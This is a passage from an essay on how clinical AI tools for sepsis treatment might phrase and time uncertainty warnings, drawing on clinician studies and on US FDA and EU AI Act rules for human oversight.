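When data are sparse, a designer might want to show the few similar cases. The simulation included a similar explanation, which showed the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation. The physicians in the eye-tracking study rated its usefulness 1.4 out of 4, the lowest of the four explanation types. But they saw it beside a recommendation supposedly based on many patients, and three cases might mean more to a doctor if only four exist. Advice to ask a colleague assumes that one is available, but junior physicians, who are the most likely to ask,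 may be alone with the patient at night.

When the treatment is ambiguous, the message can direct the doctor to information outside the record. Eleven of the 24 participants in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* said, without being asked, that they would next examine the patient or use ultrasound to find out whether more fluid would help. One said they would use this approach to settle a disagreement with the AI about how much fluid to give. The message would therefore fit what many clinicians already do, but they might learn nothing new from it.

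When a warning shows how often clinicians gave each treatment, a 50 to 50 split conveys real disagreement, but a 90 to 10 split looks like a recommendation, even if the 90 percent were following a bad habit. The message should therefore state that the figures describe past practice, not patient outcomes. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* tested a more flexible display with physicians treating sepsis. When they selected a plan, it showed how often similar patients had received that plan and estimated the risk that the patient would later need a second-line drug. This kind of display gives doctors information about their own plan without having to name a preferred one.

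These messages require the system to identify why its score is high, but the checks that separate sparse data from ambiguous treatment often fail for individual patients. A confident but wrong explanation could do more harm than none. If the message attributes the score to a lack of similar patients when the cause is a mistyped lactate value, the doctor may call a colleague and leave the error in the record. For many patients, the justified message would be the one in the last row of the table, which is also the least informative.

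The timing of a warning matters as much as its wording. A system could stay silent if the clinician has changed the dose or ordered an ultrasound within the last hour. This would spare doctors who are already responding, but it would also silence the alarm for a doctor who has just made the wrong change. Alternatively, the system could show the score whenever someone opens the patient's dosing screen and interrupt only after a large rise. This takes little attention, but a doctor who doesn't open the screen will miss smaller rises.

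Clinicians may be most receptive to AI advice when the decision is difficult. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI advice on the first fluids in a simple case of sepsis. They were more open to it for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor, often only if they could trust the data. Uncertainty scores are also most likely to be high for those later decisions, so a system that defers to clinicians whenever it is uncertain could give no advice on the decisions where they most want it.

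### Legal requirements in the United States and Europe

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently check the basis of its recommendations. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration takes the view that they usually can't do this when a decision is time-critical. An alarm about vasopressor doses in septic shock would therefore probably count as a device, even if a doctor made every final decision. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* noted in 2023 that the agency's guidance treated systems like the AI Clinician as devices.

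In the European Union, the AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval. Developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. An uncertainty message could help meet these requirements, though the Act doesn't prescribe one. A message that doctors misread as "no treatment needed" would hardly count as effective oversight. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these rules to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028.
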